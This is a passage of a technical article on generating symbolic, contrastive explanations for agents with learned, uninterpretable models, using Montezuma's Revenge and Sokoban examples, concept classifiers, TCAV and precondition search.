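# Symbolic explanations for agents whose internal models are learned and uninterpretable

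## What a plan explanation needs, and what a learned agent lacks

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose a sequence of actions before carrying any of them out. Explainable planning, a subfield that took shape in the late 2010s, studies how such a program can answer people's questions about its plans. Most of its methods assume a readable model of the task that lists each action with the conditions it requires and the changes it makes. An agent that learned its behaviour from experience usually has no such list. Its information about the task is stored in neural network weights or simulator code, which the user cannot read. To explain such an agent in symbols, a second program first has to build a small readable model, in words that the user supplies, and then answer from that model.

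### How a readable model answers "why not?"

Planning languages such as STRIPS, which dates from 1971, and PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language of 1998, describe a task in a simple way. A state is the set of facts that hold at some moment, and any fact outside the set is false. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can run), effects (facts it adds or removes) and, in many versions, a cost. Take a robot that stands in a hall and has to get into a locked office:

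| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| take key | in hall | adds "holding key" | 1 |
| unlock door | in hall, holding key | adds "door open" | 1 |
| break door | in hall | adds "door open" | 50 |
| enter office | in hall, door open | adds "in office", removes "in hall" | 1 |

The robot starts in the state {in hall}, and the goal is any state that contains "in office". A planner finds the plan "take key", "unlock door", "enter office", at a cost of 3. The user asks why the robot does not just walk in. To answer, a program steps through the user's alternative from the starting state and compares each action's preconditions with the current facts. The first action, "enter office", fails, and the explanation is that it requires "door open", which {in hall} does not contain.

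The user may then suggest breaking the door. Every precondition holds and the robot ends up in the office, so the program compares costs instead. The alternative costs 50 + 1 = 51, while the plan costs 3. An alternative can also fall short of the goal even though each of its actions succeeds. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020), which applies this style of answer to learned agents, handles that case by appending a final "goal" action that fails everywhere except in a goal state, so missing the goal counts as a failed action. If the user's alternative is at least as good as the plan, the system can switch to it.

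The alternative that the user has in mind is called the foil. The term comes from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who called the event that happened the fact and the event that did not happen the foil. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's review of the social-science literature on explanation, illustrates why the foil matters with the question of why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" answers the question if the foil is leaving the door shut, but not if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain either action.

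A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" Lipton held that such an explanation is generally easier to derive than a complete explanation of the fact alone. In the hall, one missing precondition was enough, and the user never had to see the rest of the table. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often conflate contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change in the input that would have changed the outcome.

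All of these answers deliberately describe the task and leave out how the planner searched. *Model-Based Reasoning for Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Magazzeni, 2019) gives an example of a "quick (and useless) answer", which is that the planner's heuristic, its internal scoring rule, rated the chosen action higher. This is true, but the user learns nothing from it. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) makes the same distinction between algorithm-based explanations, which suit people who debug planners, and model-based ones, which suit end users. Anyone who has the model can check whether a plan is valid and calculate its cost without knowing which program found it.

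In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) attribute the need for explanation to a mismatch between the proposed plan and what the user expected. A user who asks "why A rather than B?" has often specified only part of a plan, and Krarup and colleagues argue that the system can usually answer only by generating a hypothetical plan that includes B and leaves out A. In an example from Magazzeni's slides, a user asks why a robot did not recharge at a certain waypoint. The system adds "charged at that waypoint" to the goals, runs the planner again and compares the two plans.

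Magazzeni also sets two reasonable conditions that a supervisor in a company would impose. The explanation must come from the planner the supervisor already trusts, and it must use the model the company's engineers built and verified. A learned agent has no verified symbolic model, so any explanation the user reads comes from a substitute. Such an explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate process builds it after the decision, without changing how the agent decides.

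### What a learned agent offers instead

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment or a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps each state to an action, to increase its total reward over time. In modern systems, a neural network usually represents the policy, or a value function that estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The states may be screen images or raw computer memory. This procedure does not produce a list of preconditions. Researchers can ask which inputs influenced the network's choice, but *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, by Baier, Keane and colleagues, points out that the answer does not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with the action's consequences.

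What a second program can explain about such an agent depends on what it can sample. Sreedharan and colleagues write the agent's own model as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, C⟩. S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. The transition function T takes a state and an action and returns either the next state or a failure state, ⊥. The cost function C returns the cost of taking that action in that state. The user doesn't need to understand any of this model. The explaining program only needs to sample it by picking a state, trying an action and recording the result. Three quite different kinds of agent can fit this description, and a sample means something different for each.

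The easiest case is a planner that searches with a simulator. T is then the simulator's code, which the planner used to make its plan. The explaining program can try any action in any state it can reach and get exactly the result the planner would have got.

An agent with a learned dynamics model uses a neural network in place of the simulator, often one that works on compressed internal states. A program can query the network as freely as a simulator, but it returns predictions. If the network has wrongly learned that an obstacle is harmless, samples from it will repeat the mistake. This is useful for understanding the agent, but it misleads anyone trying to learn the rules of the task.

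A model-free policy is harder to explain because it has no transition function T to query. It only maps states to actions, perhaps with value estimates attached. The explaining program has to take transitions from the training simulator or from stored experience, either of which Sreedharan and Kambhampati accept as a model, in their broad sense of the word, in *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*. The rules it finds describe the environment, and the policy's choices may not depend on them. The explanation therefore relies much more than it would for a planner on the assumption, made by Sreedharan and colleagues, that the agent's decision process is sound for its model.

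Another line of work, which includes *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), infers logical rules from an agent's observed behaviour. Such rules can describe when the agent jumps, but on their own they do not show what would have happened if it had walked, which is what the user with a foil wants to know.

### The skull, the key and two foils

The standard example in this literature is the first screen of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari platform game long used as a benchmark for reinforcement learning. The player's character, Panama Joe, starts on the highest platform and has to reach a key. A skull moves around on the lowest level, in his way. In Sreedharan and colleagues' version, the agent's plan is for Joe to go down to the lowest level, jump over the skull and reach the key, at a total cost of 20.

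The user proposes two foils. Joe could walk left through the skull, or he could attack it and continue to the key. The original game has no attack action, but the researchers added one for the example. The system can run both foils in its internal model. Walking left ends in the failure state, while attacking works but has a much higher cost than jumping. The method should explain that "move left" has the precondition "no skull on the left", which is false at that point, and that "attack" has a cost of at least 500 whenever there is a skull on the left.

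The game lets Joe walk into the skull, which kills him. For their experiments, the researchers counted any action that killed Joe as a failure, along with any action other than a deliberate "do nothing" that left him where he was. "No skull on the left" is a precondition of moving left only under this definition of failure. The definition is sensible, but somebody has to choose one for every new task before an explanation can identify the missing precondition.

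Replaying the foil would let the user watch Joe die, but it would not show the rule behind his death. The user might conclude that skulls kill on contact, that this stretch of floor is deadly, or that Joe should have waited a moment longer. A replay would explain the attack even less well, because the attack's high cost is a number in the cost function and may not appear on the screen.

Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, have a similar gap. A good one would highlight the skull, but it would not show whether Joe must avoid the skull or collect it. Sreedharan and colleagues cite work by Atrey and colleagues (2019) on how such maps can be confusing, and their own user study, on a different puzzle game, suggests the same. According to *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026), an expert who inspects a network offline may well understand an explanation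 in terms of input features, but a user in the middle of an interaction may not, because the user does not know the underlying model and reasons from common sense.

### Vocabulary mismatch

Both failures stem from what Sreedharan and Kambhampati call vocabulary mismatch, in which the system may reason about the task in terms that a user with the relevant background does not understand. The agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* may work on pixels or on the bytes of the game machine's memory, with no separate item for "skull" or "ladder". In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) compare this to a physician who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague. A learned agent may have no wording to adjust, because its internal representations may not translate directly into any human vocabulary.

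A symbolic translation helps only if the user understands its symbols. Some algorithms can take a raw state space and invent a set of facts that a planner can use. But many different symbolic models can generate the same transitions, and these algorithms have no criterion for selecting the one whose facts match the user's words. They may produce a precondition such as "p17 must be false", which explains nothing to the user. Sreedharan and Kambhampati conclude that people have to supply at least part of the vocabulary.

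### Should the symbols sit outside the agent or inside it?

Researchers have argued for decades over whether intelligent systems need to reason in symbols. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) argues that an agent needs a symbolic interface however it reasons internally, in terms that already mean something to its users. Without one, either people must learn to understand the machine's internal representations, which the paper dismisses as a poor way to design our own future, or the two sides must exchange raw data such as images, videos and motion trajectories. Raw data demands too much of people once a task involves long sequences of decisions and explicit rules. Even in basketball, where most of the skill is tacit, players have named their moves so they don't have to communicate this way. The symbolic interface can be used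 alongside pictures and demonstrations, and it would also let people give the agent advice.

This is a position paper, and its most important step, the claim that raw data imposes an "intolerably high cognitive load", is plausible but not backed by measurement. The argument is most convincing for tasks like the skull, where a short rule exists and a video conveys it badly. It is weaker where nobody could state the reason for a decision briefly. Even if accepted in full, the argument shows only that an interface would be useful, not that what the interface conveys about the agent is true.

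That last worry motivates the opposite demand, that engineers build the agent itself on readable features. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the network first predicts a set of concepts that people chose and then decides from those alone. This guarantees that the system considered the concepts in the explanation. Sreedharan and Kambhampati concede this advantage but object that such a system can do no better than its original vocabulary allows. They also point to the prevailing view in reinforcement learning, which they attribute to Richard Sutton, David Silver and others, that hand-made representations get in the way of more general and scalable methods, though they add that the question is still widely debated. The disagreement is about whether it is worse to risk missing good solutions by confining the agent to a user's concepts, or to let the agent choose its own representation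 and need somebody to check the translation.

### The process in five steps

The post hoc approach carries the second of those risks but is designed to keep it small. When the user raises a foil, the system runs it in the agent's model to check whether it fails or only costs too much.

1. The system collects concepts. These are yes-or-no properties of a state that the user considers relevant, such as "skull on the left", "on a ladder" or "holding the key".
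2. It trains a classifier for each concept on examples of states where the concept holds and states where it does not. A program can then read the user's concepts off the agent's internal states.
3. It samples. Starting from states along the plan and the foil, it tries actions in the agent's model and records which ones fail and what the others cost.
4. It fits a partial model, and only the part that the question calls for: one missing precondition for "move left", or a lower bound on cost for "attack". Because the samples stay close to the plan and the foil, the result may hold only there. In the game as a whole Joe can get past a skull if he has a sword, but he cannot obtain one on the first screen, so the shorter rule, no skull next to him, is correct for that screen.
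5. It answers the user, or reports that the concepts do not suffice. The report is possible because the system does not depend on the user's vocabulary to evaluate the foil. It can establish in its own model that walking left fails, and if every candidate precondition on the user's list is absent from some state where walking left succeeds, then the list is missing a concept and the system has grounds to ask for more.

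## Turning the agent's states into the user's concepts

The classifier for each concept takes one of the agent's states as input and outputs yes or no. Sreedharan and colleagues write ℂ for the whole set of classifiers and ℂ(s) for the concepts that come out true in state s:

ℂ(s) = {cᵢ ∈ ℂ : cᵢ(s) = 1}

Suppose the vocabulary is "on a ladder", "holding the key", "skull on the left" and "skull on the right". Just before Joe jumps, the four classifiers output 0, 0, 1 and 0, so ℂ(s) = {skull on the left}. This set leaves out Joe's exact position and the score. Any two states with the same true concepts count as one state, so an explanation can only include differences that change whether some concept is true.

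### Naming concepts and giving examples

Sreedharan and colleagues ask for facts that the user associates with the task and believes could affect an action's effects or cost. Subject experts can list these facts, or the user can watch the agent for a while and then note what seemed to matter.

The user can then label example states for the classifiers, even if the agent never handles images. Sreedharan and Kambhampati require only that the user can see some picture of the state. For example, a player can mark the Atari screens that show a skull to Joe's left, and the program can store the memory bytes behind each screen as the training example, so the player never has to look at the bytes.

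The agent's actions also need names that the user understands. Atari actions already have them, but a robot arm's actions may be small changes in joint angles, while its user thinks of picking up a cup. Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest having the user label segments of the robot's behaviour so that a program can learn which movements count as "pick up". Some concepts depend on more than the current state. For example, a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. Sreedharan and colleagues propose using classifiers over sequences of states and actions for these concepts, but their experiments use only single states.

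In the symbolic models, a precondition can only be a list of positive concepts that must all hold, which rules out "no skull on the left". The program therefore adds a negated version of each concept, whose value is the opposite of the classifier's output. This doubles the vocabulary but needs no extra labels. The experiments needed these negations, because the correct missing precondition was a negated concept for three of the four *Montezuma's Revenge* foils: not on the rope, not on the left ledge, and no skull on the left.

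A program can handle "or" in the same way, by computing "no skull next to Joe, or Joe has a sword" from two classifiers and treating it as one concept. Any formula in propositional logic can be rewritten as a list of such "or" conditions that must all hold, so in principle the restriction excludes no formula. But the list of candidates grows quickly. Each concept can be included as it is, negated or left out of an "or" condition, so ten concepts give 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 possible conditions. The program can generate them all without asking the user for more input, but the experiments added only the negations.

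### Relations and numbers

"Skull on the left" is a relation between two objects, and a user may want to use "next to" for any pair. If the task has a fixed, finite set of objects, a program can list each combination as a separate yes-or-no concept. With Joe, a skull, a key and a ladder, "x is next to y" gives 4 × 3 = 12 concepts for ordered pairs of different objects, or 6 if order doesn't matter. In general, a relation with k places over n objects gives at most nᵏ concepts.

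Sreedharan and Kambhampati suggest that the user teach the system a relation by first labelling the relevant objects and then giving positive and negative examples. A single classifier that takes a pair of objects could then fill in all 12 facts, so the amount of labelling need not grow with the list of facts. But adding a second skull lengthens the list from 12 ordered pairs to 20, and a rule learned about the first skull does not automatically apply to the second.

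Thresholds turn numbers into concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) uses concepts such as "paddle Y > 0" and "ball velocity X < −1". Its version of CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, turns four numbers into 12 concepts, and its version of Pong has 228. All of these are readable, but few users would come up with 228 concepts unprompted, or care about the difference between neighbouring thresholds.

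### The Montezuma and Sokoban vocabularies

Sreedharan and colleagues tested their method on two screens of *Montezuma's Revenge* and on two variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes a box to a target. One version of Sokoban-switch lets the player push the box only when a switch is on. In another, having the switch on only reduces the penalty for pushing. In Sokoban-cell, pushing the box from certain pink cells carries a larger penalty.

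| | Montezuma, per screen | Sokoban-switch | Sokoban-cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who named the concepts | the researchers | 6 graduate students | 7 graduate students |
| Distinct concepts named | 10 | 25 | 38 |
| Concepts used | 10 | 18 | 32 |
| Concepts after adding negations | 20 | 36 | 64 |
| Positive examples per concept | about 600 for most | 216 on average | 178 on average |
| Classifier input | memory bytes | image | image |
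| Classifier type | AdaBoost | convolutional network | convolutional network |
| Mean test accuracy | 99.72% | 99.46% | 99.34% |

For Montezuma, the researchers chose concepts that they believed were relevant, including the ones needed to explain their foils. To gather states, they ran 5,000 episodes for the first screen and 4,000 for the other, starting at random points along the plan and taking random actions. Two concepts had slightly fewer than 600 positive examples, with 563 for "skull on the right" and 546 for "skull on the left". Each concept had twice as many negative examples as positive ones. The researchers trained on 70% of the examples and tested on the rest. They used AdaBoost, an algorithm that combines many simple rules. By default, each rule compares a single byte with a threshold. Accuracy ranged from 98.57% to 100% across the concepts.

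The Sokoban vocabulary is a better test of the idea because it came from students who did not know the research. They played the game in a web browser, saw three sample concepts from Pac-Man, and then described what they thought mattered for particular actions. The researchers merged duplicates, skipped entries that described strategies instead of states, and dropped two concepts from each list that they could not understand. They then filtered the remaining concepts by how often each appeared in game states. This filter makes training easier, but it could remove a rare concept that is the reason a foil fails.

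The researchers, not the students, produced the labels by writing a script for each concept that sorted states into positive and negative examples. In Montezuma, the script used game-specific logic and memory bytes, and the classifier also received the memory bytes as input. The 99.72% therefore measures how well AdaBoost can recover a rule the researchers had already written, not how well a classifier can learn a concept from a person. A script also applies the same definition every time, whereas two people may disagree about how close a skull must be to count as "on the left", and one person's definition may drift over an afternoon of labelling.

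The experiments also did not test how much work human labelling takes. Labelling about 600 positive and 1,200 negative examples for each of ten concepts requires 18,000 yes-or-no judgements for one screen, or 25 hours at five seconds each. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that collecting everything from a single user may be taxing. They suggest shared databases of common concepts for each domain, like the one Cai and colleagues built for medical images in 2019, or ready-made object recognisers for everyday settings.

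The accuracy figures need some care, partly because errors add up over a vocabulary. If each of the 32 Sokoban-cell classifiers were right 99.34% of the time and their errors were independent, all 32 would be right in about 81% of states (0.9934³²). The same calculation gives 91% for Sokoban-switch and 97% for a Montezuma screen.

The mix of test examples matters as well. A third of the Montezuma examples were positive, but in states sampled from the game, the frequency of a concept ranged from 0.0005 to 0.206. If a concept holds in only 5 states out of 10,000, a classifier that wrongly outputs "yes" in 1% of the other states will raise about 100 false alarms. Most of its positive outputs will be wrong even though its overall accuracy is about 99%. To reduce false positives, the researchers accepted a concept on the first screen only if the classifier gave it a probability above 0.55. Their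 search also allows for classifier errors by treating the outputs as noisy evidence.

### Classifying the state or the network's activations

All of these classifiers took the observed state as input. Sreedharan and colleagues also mention training classifiers on the agent's activations, the numbers its neural network computes in its intermediate layers, but they did not try this.

A classifier over the observed state can show that a concept holds in the situation the agent faces. That is enough for a rule such as "moving left requires that there is no skull on the left", because the rule is about the task. But the classifier would be the same for every agent that plays the game, including one whose network ignores skulls.

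A classifier trained on a layer's activations is specific to one network. If it predicts "skull on the left" accurately for new states, that layer contains information about the skull, though the agent may not use it when it decides. If the classifier fails, the network may have discarded the information, or the classifier may be too simple to find it.

Sometimes the kind of agent determines what the classifier can take as input. A planner that searches with a simulator may have no neural network, and so no activations to classify. A learned dynamics model may predict only compressed internal vectors, in which case the classifier has to use those vectors unless another network can turn them back into images.

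### Concept activation vectors

Defining a concept by examples and looking for it inside a network has a well-known precedent in image classification. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's classification of zebras.

The user collects pictures of striped things (Kim and colleagues used sets of about 30 from a search engine) and some random pictures. The program runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary and points towards the striped side.

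The next step is to ask how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. Let f(x) be the layer's activations for picture x, and let h be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the zebra score. If v has length 1, the sensitivity of the score to the concept is:

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and v = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient ∇h at some picture is (2, −1), then S = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The positive sign means more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S is positive, so if S is positive for 80 out of 100 zebra pictures, the TCAV score is 0.8.

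Random pictures also produce a vector, but a meaningless one. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The vector can also capture something the user did not intend. When the researchers used a "CEO" vector to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were all pinstripes, possibly because of the suits and ties in the example pictures.

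Applied to a policy network that plays Montezuma, TCAV could show that "skull on the left" raises the network's score for jumping. But the user asked what was wrong with walking left, and the answer depends on what happens after Joe walks. That information is in the transition function T, while TCAV only examines the network's score for an action in the current state. TCAV is even less able to explain what is wrong with the attack foil, which is a total cost that builds up over several actions. Sreedharan and colleagues also use user-defined concepts, but they use their classifiers to translate transitions sampled from the agent's model, which show what follows an action.

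### Getting by with fewer labels

Some of the most detailed work on how much labelling is needed comes from the rival design, in which the agent's own policy has to choose actions using the concepts. The standard way to train such a policy requires concept labels for every state the agent visits. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024) found that this took between 1 million and 15 million labels on each of five tasks. Their method, LICORICE, used between 300 and 5,000 and earned nearly the same reward.

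LICORICE works in rounds. The current policy plays the game and collects unlabelled states, keeping only a random few to avoid filling the set with near-identical frames. Five concept models, each trained separately on the labels so far, then predict the concepts in these states, and the program requests labels where the models disagree most. For a concept with distinct categories, the disagreement is one minus the share of models that give the most common answer. If three models output "door open" and two output "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably add little. The program retrains the concept part of the network on the enlarged set, freezes it, and trains the part that chooses actions. The improved policy then reaches new parts of the game and collects states there for the next round.

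| Task | Labelled states, standard training | Labelled states, LICORICE | Concept error, LICORICE | Labelling error, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (fetch a key, open a door) | 4 million | 300 | 5% | 30% |
| DynamicObstacles (avoid moving balls) | 1 million | 300 | 0% | 13% |
| Boxing | 15 million | 3,000 | 5% | 82% |
| Pong | 10 million | 5,000 | 24% | 87% |

In the fifth task, an image-based CartPole, LICORICE used 500 labels instead of 4 million.

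These budgets count labelled states, and each state needs an answer for every concept. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so 300 states require 3,600 answers, and Boxing's 3,000 states with 8 concepts require 24,000. That is still far fewer than standard training needs, but not obviously less work than the 18,000 judgements estimated above for a Montezuma screen. The Boxing answers are also harder to give, because they are pixel positions. Ye and colleagues also simulated their human labellers, taking the labels in this comparison from the games' source code or memory.

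LICORICE's method of selecting states could help with post hoc explanations, because random walks from a plan also produce long runs of almost identical states, and labelling all of them wastes effort. In DoorKey, the concept error rose from 5% to 20% when Ye and colleagues removed the step that thins out similar states, and to 16% when they removed the selection by disagreement.

### Vision-language models as labellers

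A vision-language model answers questions about images, so in principle it can replace both the human labeller and the trained classifier. Robotics researchers already use such models this way for planning. The system in *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025) describes the starting state symbolically by evaluating a set of predicates, some of them directly on camera images. It then plans with learned PDDL-style actions.

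The last column of the table gives the error rate when Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, to label the states. The Boxing and Pong results probably understate how well the model would label a typical user's concepts, because the concepts in those games are exact positions or speeds with hundreds of possible values. DoorKey is a fairer test. GPT-4o was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, even though the grid is tiny and the question has only two possible answers, and 19% to 33% of the time about whether the agent could move in a given direction. In CartPole, it estimated the cart's position and the pole's angle well but their velocities badly. Velocity is also hard for trained classifiers. Those of Raman and colleagues were at least 95% accurate in every other task but only 85% accurate in CartPole, because of the velocity concepts.

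Newer models may do better, but *ViPlan* (2025), a benchmark that tests vision-language models on individual predicates, suggests that some everyday relations were still difficult a year later. In its household tasks, even the best models stayed below 90% accuracy on predicates such as "next to", "open" and "reachable". They were more accurate on "holding" and "inside", which have clearer definitions. A user would use a concept like "next to" to explain the skull. If each concept were 90% accurate and errors were independent, a description of ten concepts would be entirely correct only 35% of the time.

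How accurate concept labels need to be depends on their use. In DoorKey, a policy trained on GPT-4o's labels got 31% of its concepts wrong and still earned 83% of the maximum reward, because a wrong concept harms a policy only if it changes the action. Raman and colleagues found a larger effect in CartPole, where policies scored 43 out of 100 with classifiers that were 85% accurate, and 77 with 95% accuracy and only three concepts. They also proved that high average accuracy guarantees nothing in the worst case, because a few errors can fall on the states that most need to be told apart. Explanations are directly exposed to this risk, since an explanation may depend on a single concept in the one state where the foil fails, and the user has no reward score to reveal that the label was wrong.

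## Explaining why a proposed alternative fails or costs more

Once the classifiers can turn any state into a list of concepts, a program can search for the missing precondition or the cost bound that answers the user's question. Sreedharan and colleagues use a separate search for each. In both, they assume that the concepts can stand in for the agent's real states, at least near the plan and the foil.

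### When a symbolic model matches the agent's model

A symbolic model is a local symbolic approximation of the agent's model if the two agree on a chosen set of states, Ŝ. Let a* and C* be the symbolic versions of an action a and of the cost function C. For every state s in Ŝ and every action a, the definition requires that:

1. a*(ℂ(s)) = ℂ(T(s, a)). Applying the symbolic action to the concepts gives the same result as running the real action and then classifying the new state. If the real action fails, the symbolic one fails too.
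2. C*(ℂ(s), a) = C(s, a). The two actions cost the same.
3. The symbolic goal is the list of concepts that are true in every goal state in Ŝ.

The equation for transitions is the hardest to satisfy. Its left side depends only on ℂ(s), so taking the same action in any two states with the same concepts must lead to states with the same concepts. Take the vocabulary "on a ladder", "holding the key", "skull on the left" and "skull on the right". None of these is true when Joe stands in the middle of an empty platform or at the left end of a ledge. But "move left" takes him one step along the platform in the first state and over the edge to his death in the second. No symbolic model with only these four concepts can predict both outcomes. Adding the concept "on the left ledge" distinguishes the two states.

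The equation can also be violated when the action succeeds. Suppose the classifier for "skull on the left" outputs "yes" at any distance up to 20 pixels. The same concepts hold for Joe at 25 pixels from the skull as at 100, but a ten-pixel step to the left makes "skull on the left" true in the first case and leaves it false in the second. Almost any vocabulary a person would choose will violate the equation somewhere in this way. To explain a failure, though, the concepts only have to determine whether the action works, not everything that happens next.

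The cost equation also needs a concept for anything that changes the cost. In Sokoban-cell, pushing the box costs 10 in the pink region and 1 elsewhere, so the equation fails without a concept such as "on a pink cell". If the goal states have no concept in common, the symbolic goal is an empty list, which every state satisfies. The artificial "goal" action described earlier solves this if it counts as one of the actions, because two states with the same concepts must then either both be goals or both not be.

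Sreedharan and colleagues prove that if Ŝ and A are finite, some vocabulary always gives an exact local approximation. Their proof invents one concept for every state. A region with 1,000 states gets 1,000 concepts, from "this is state 1" to "this is state 1,000". The symbolic model then lists the result and cost of each action in each state, and each action's precondition rules out the states where it fails. (The published proof joins these exclusions with "or", but it needs "and", because "not state 4 or not state 9" is true everywhere. The result still holds.)

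With this vocabulary, the explanation for Joe's death would be that moving left doesn't work in state 417. So the proof shows that symbolic models are expressive enough in principle, but not that a user's own 10 or 32 concepts are sufficient. The program has to check that separately for each question.

Another of their results is more useful in practice because it lets a program compare the plan with the foil without modelling the rest of the game. If a local approximation covers every state that the plan and the foil pass through, it ranks the two in the same order as the agent's model does, since by definition it matches the model's failures and costs in those states.

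### Searching for the missing precondition

The program first runs the foil in the agent's model to find the first action that fails and the state in which it fails. It then searches as follows:

1. List every concept that is absent from the failing state. These are the candidates, since the explanation has to be a precondition that did not hold.
2. Draw a state s from the neighbourhood of the plan and the foil.
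3. Try the failed action in s. If it fails again, ignore this state.
4. If it works, strike out every candidate that is absent from s. An action cannot run without its preconditions, so one success without a concept rules that concept out.
5. If no candidates remain, stop and report that the vocabulary is incomplete.
6. Otherwise, go back to step 2 until the number of draws reaches a fixed budget, ℓ. Then return any candidate that remains.

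If H is the set of candidates, step 4 replaces H with H ∩ ℂ(s).

Suppose the user has named "skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key", and the program has added their negations. Joe tries to walk left into the skull. He isn't on a ladder and doesn't have the key, so the candidates are "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The search might then go like this:

| State | No skull on the left | On a ladder | Holding the key | "Move left" works | Remaining candidates |
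|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe next to the skull (the failing state) | no | no | no | no | all three |
| Joe has just taken the key | yes | no | yes | yes | no skull on the left, holding the key |
| Joe halfway up a ladder | yes | yes | no | no | no change |
| Joe on the lowest level, skull far away | yes | no | no | yes | no skull on the left |

After the search checks the two states where moving left works, the only remaining candidate precondition is "no skull on the left". Moving left also has the precondition "not on a ladder", because the researchers count an action as a failure if it leaves Joe where he was. The search never considers that precondition, since Joe already satisfied it when he met the skull. Sreedharan and colleagues chose to look for a single unmet precondition instead of the full list, citing Miller's finding that people prefer selective explanations.

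When only one candidate remains, it must be the missing precondition, provided that the classifiers are right and the vocabulary contains all the action's preconditions. Something the action needs was absent from the failing state, and the search has ruled out everything else on the list. The assumption about the vocabulary is the weak point. If the user never mentioned skulls, "holding the key" could be the last candidate left until the program happened to draw a state in which Joe walks left without the key.

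If several candidates remain when the budget runs out, the basic version returns any one of them. For example, if it stopped after the second row of the table, it could give the user the explanation that Joe needs the key to walk left.

Concepts that are nearly always true are the hardest to eliminate, because the program rarely draws a state without them. The rarest Montezuma concept held in 0.05% of sampled states, so its negation held in 99.95%. If that concept were true where the foil failed, its negation would become a candidate. Even if irrelevant to the action, the negation would have about a 78% chance (0.9995⁵⁰⁰) of surviving 500 independent draws of states where the action worked. In the experiments, however, the search narrowed to the expected concept for all four Montezuma foils within a budget of 500. This required a version of the search that gives each candidate a probability,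 because mistakes by some of the less accurate classifiers had eliminated the true precondition.

Sreedharan and colleagues trace this way of striking out concepts to research on learning action models by Carbonell and Gil (1990) and by Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*. Stern and Juba wanted plans that were guaranteed to work, so they learned a conservative model from plans that had already succeeded. Such a model can keep a precondition that the action doesn't need. The planner may then miss some plans, but the ones it finds are safe. In an explanation, however, an unnecessary precondition is a false statement about the game.

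The search also wastes information by ignoring failures. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones. It keeps track of all the action models that fit the observations and derives two from them: a pessimistic one that never allows a wrong step, and an optimistic one that can be used to speculate about whether a plan exists. A failure would help in the example above. Suppose the program has seen only the first two rows of the table, so that "no skull on the left" and "holding the key" both remain candidates. It then samples a state in which Joe has the key and stands on the ground with a skull on his left, and moving left fails. Since Joe has the key, the skull must be the reason, again assuming that the vocabulary is complete.

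### How far from the plan to sample

The program can sample nearby states by taking random walks from the plan or the foil and stopping each one after a fixed number of steps. Two states therefore count as close if the agent can get from one to the other in a few actions, even if they look very different on the screen.

Sreedharan and Kambhampati show that the length of the walk can change the explanation. In their example, a sword lets Joe get past a skull. If the walks stay on the first screen, where he can't get a sword, they never include a safe move into a skull, so the rule "not next to the skull" remains a candidate. If they reach parts of the game where he has a sword, a single safe encounter eliminates that rule. The correct rule for the whole game is "not next to the skull, or holding a sword". Unless this combined condition is on the list of candidates, the search may find no explanation.

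Short walks therefore tend to give simpler rules, which helps a user who only wants to know about this foil. But the user may still believe "Joe can't touch skulls" several screens later. The program could easily make the explanation less misleading by adding that the rule is for the first screen.

Short walks also make coincidences harder to detect. Suppose Joe is under a rope when he meets the skull, and no walk returns him there after the skull has moved on. Then "not under the rope" passes every test that "no skull on the left" passes. Both rules can belong to exact local approximations, because adding a concept to an action's preconditions changes nothing within Ŝ if the concept is true in every state of Ŝ where the action works. So the definition allows several correct models and gives no basis for preferring the one that includes the actual cause of death. Longer walks would rule out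 the rope but would also bring in more exceptions like the sword.

### Either-or conditions

The sword rule is one of the "or" conditions described earlier, and n concepts give 3ⁿ − 1 of them (59,048 for ten concepts). Most of them can't explain a given failure, because the condition must be false in the failing state, and an "or" condition is false only if all of its parts are false. For each concept, either the concept or its negation is false in that state, so the condition can include the false version or leave the concept out. This leaves 2ⁿ − 1 candidates to search, or 1,023 for ten concepts.

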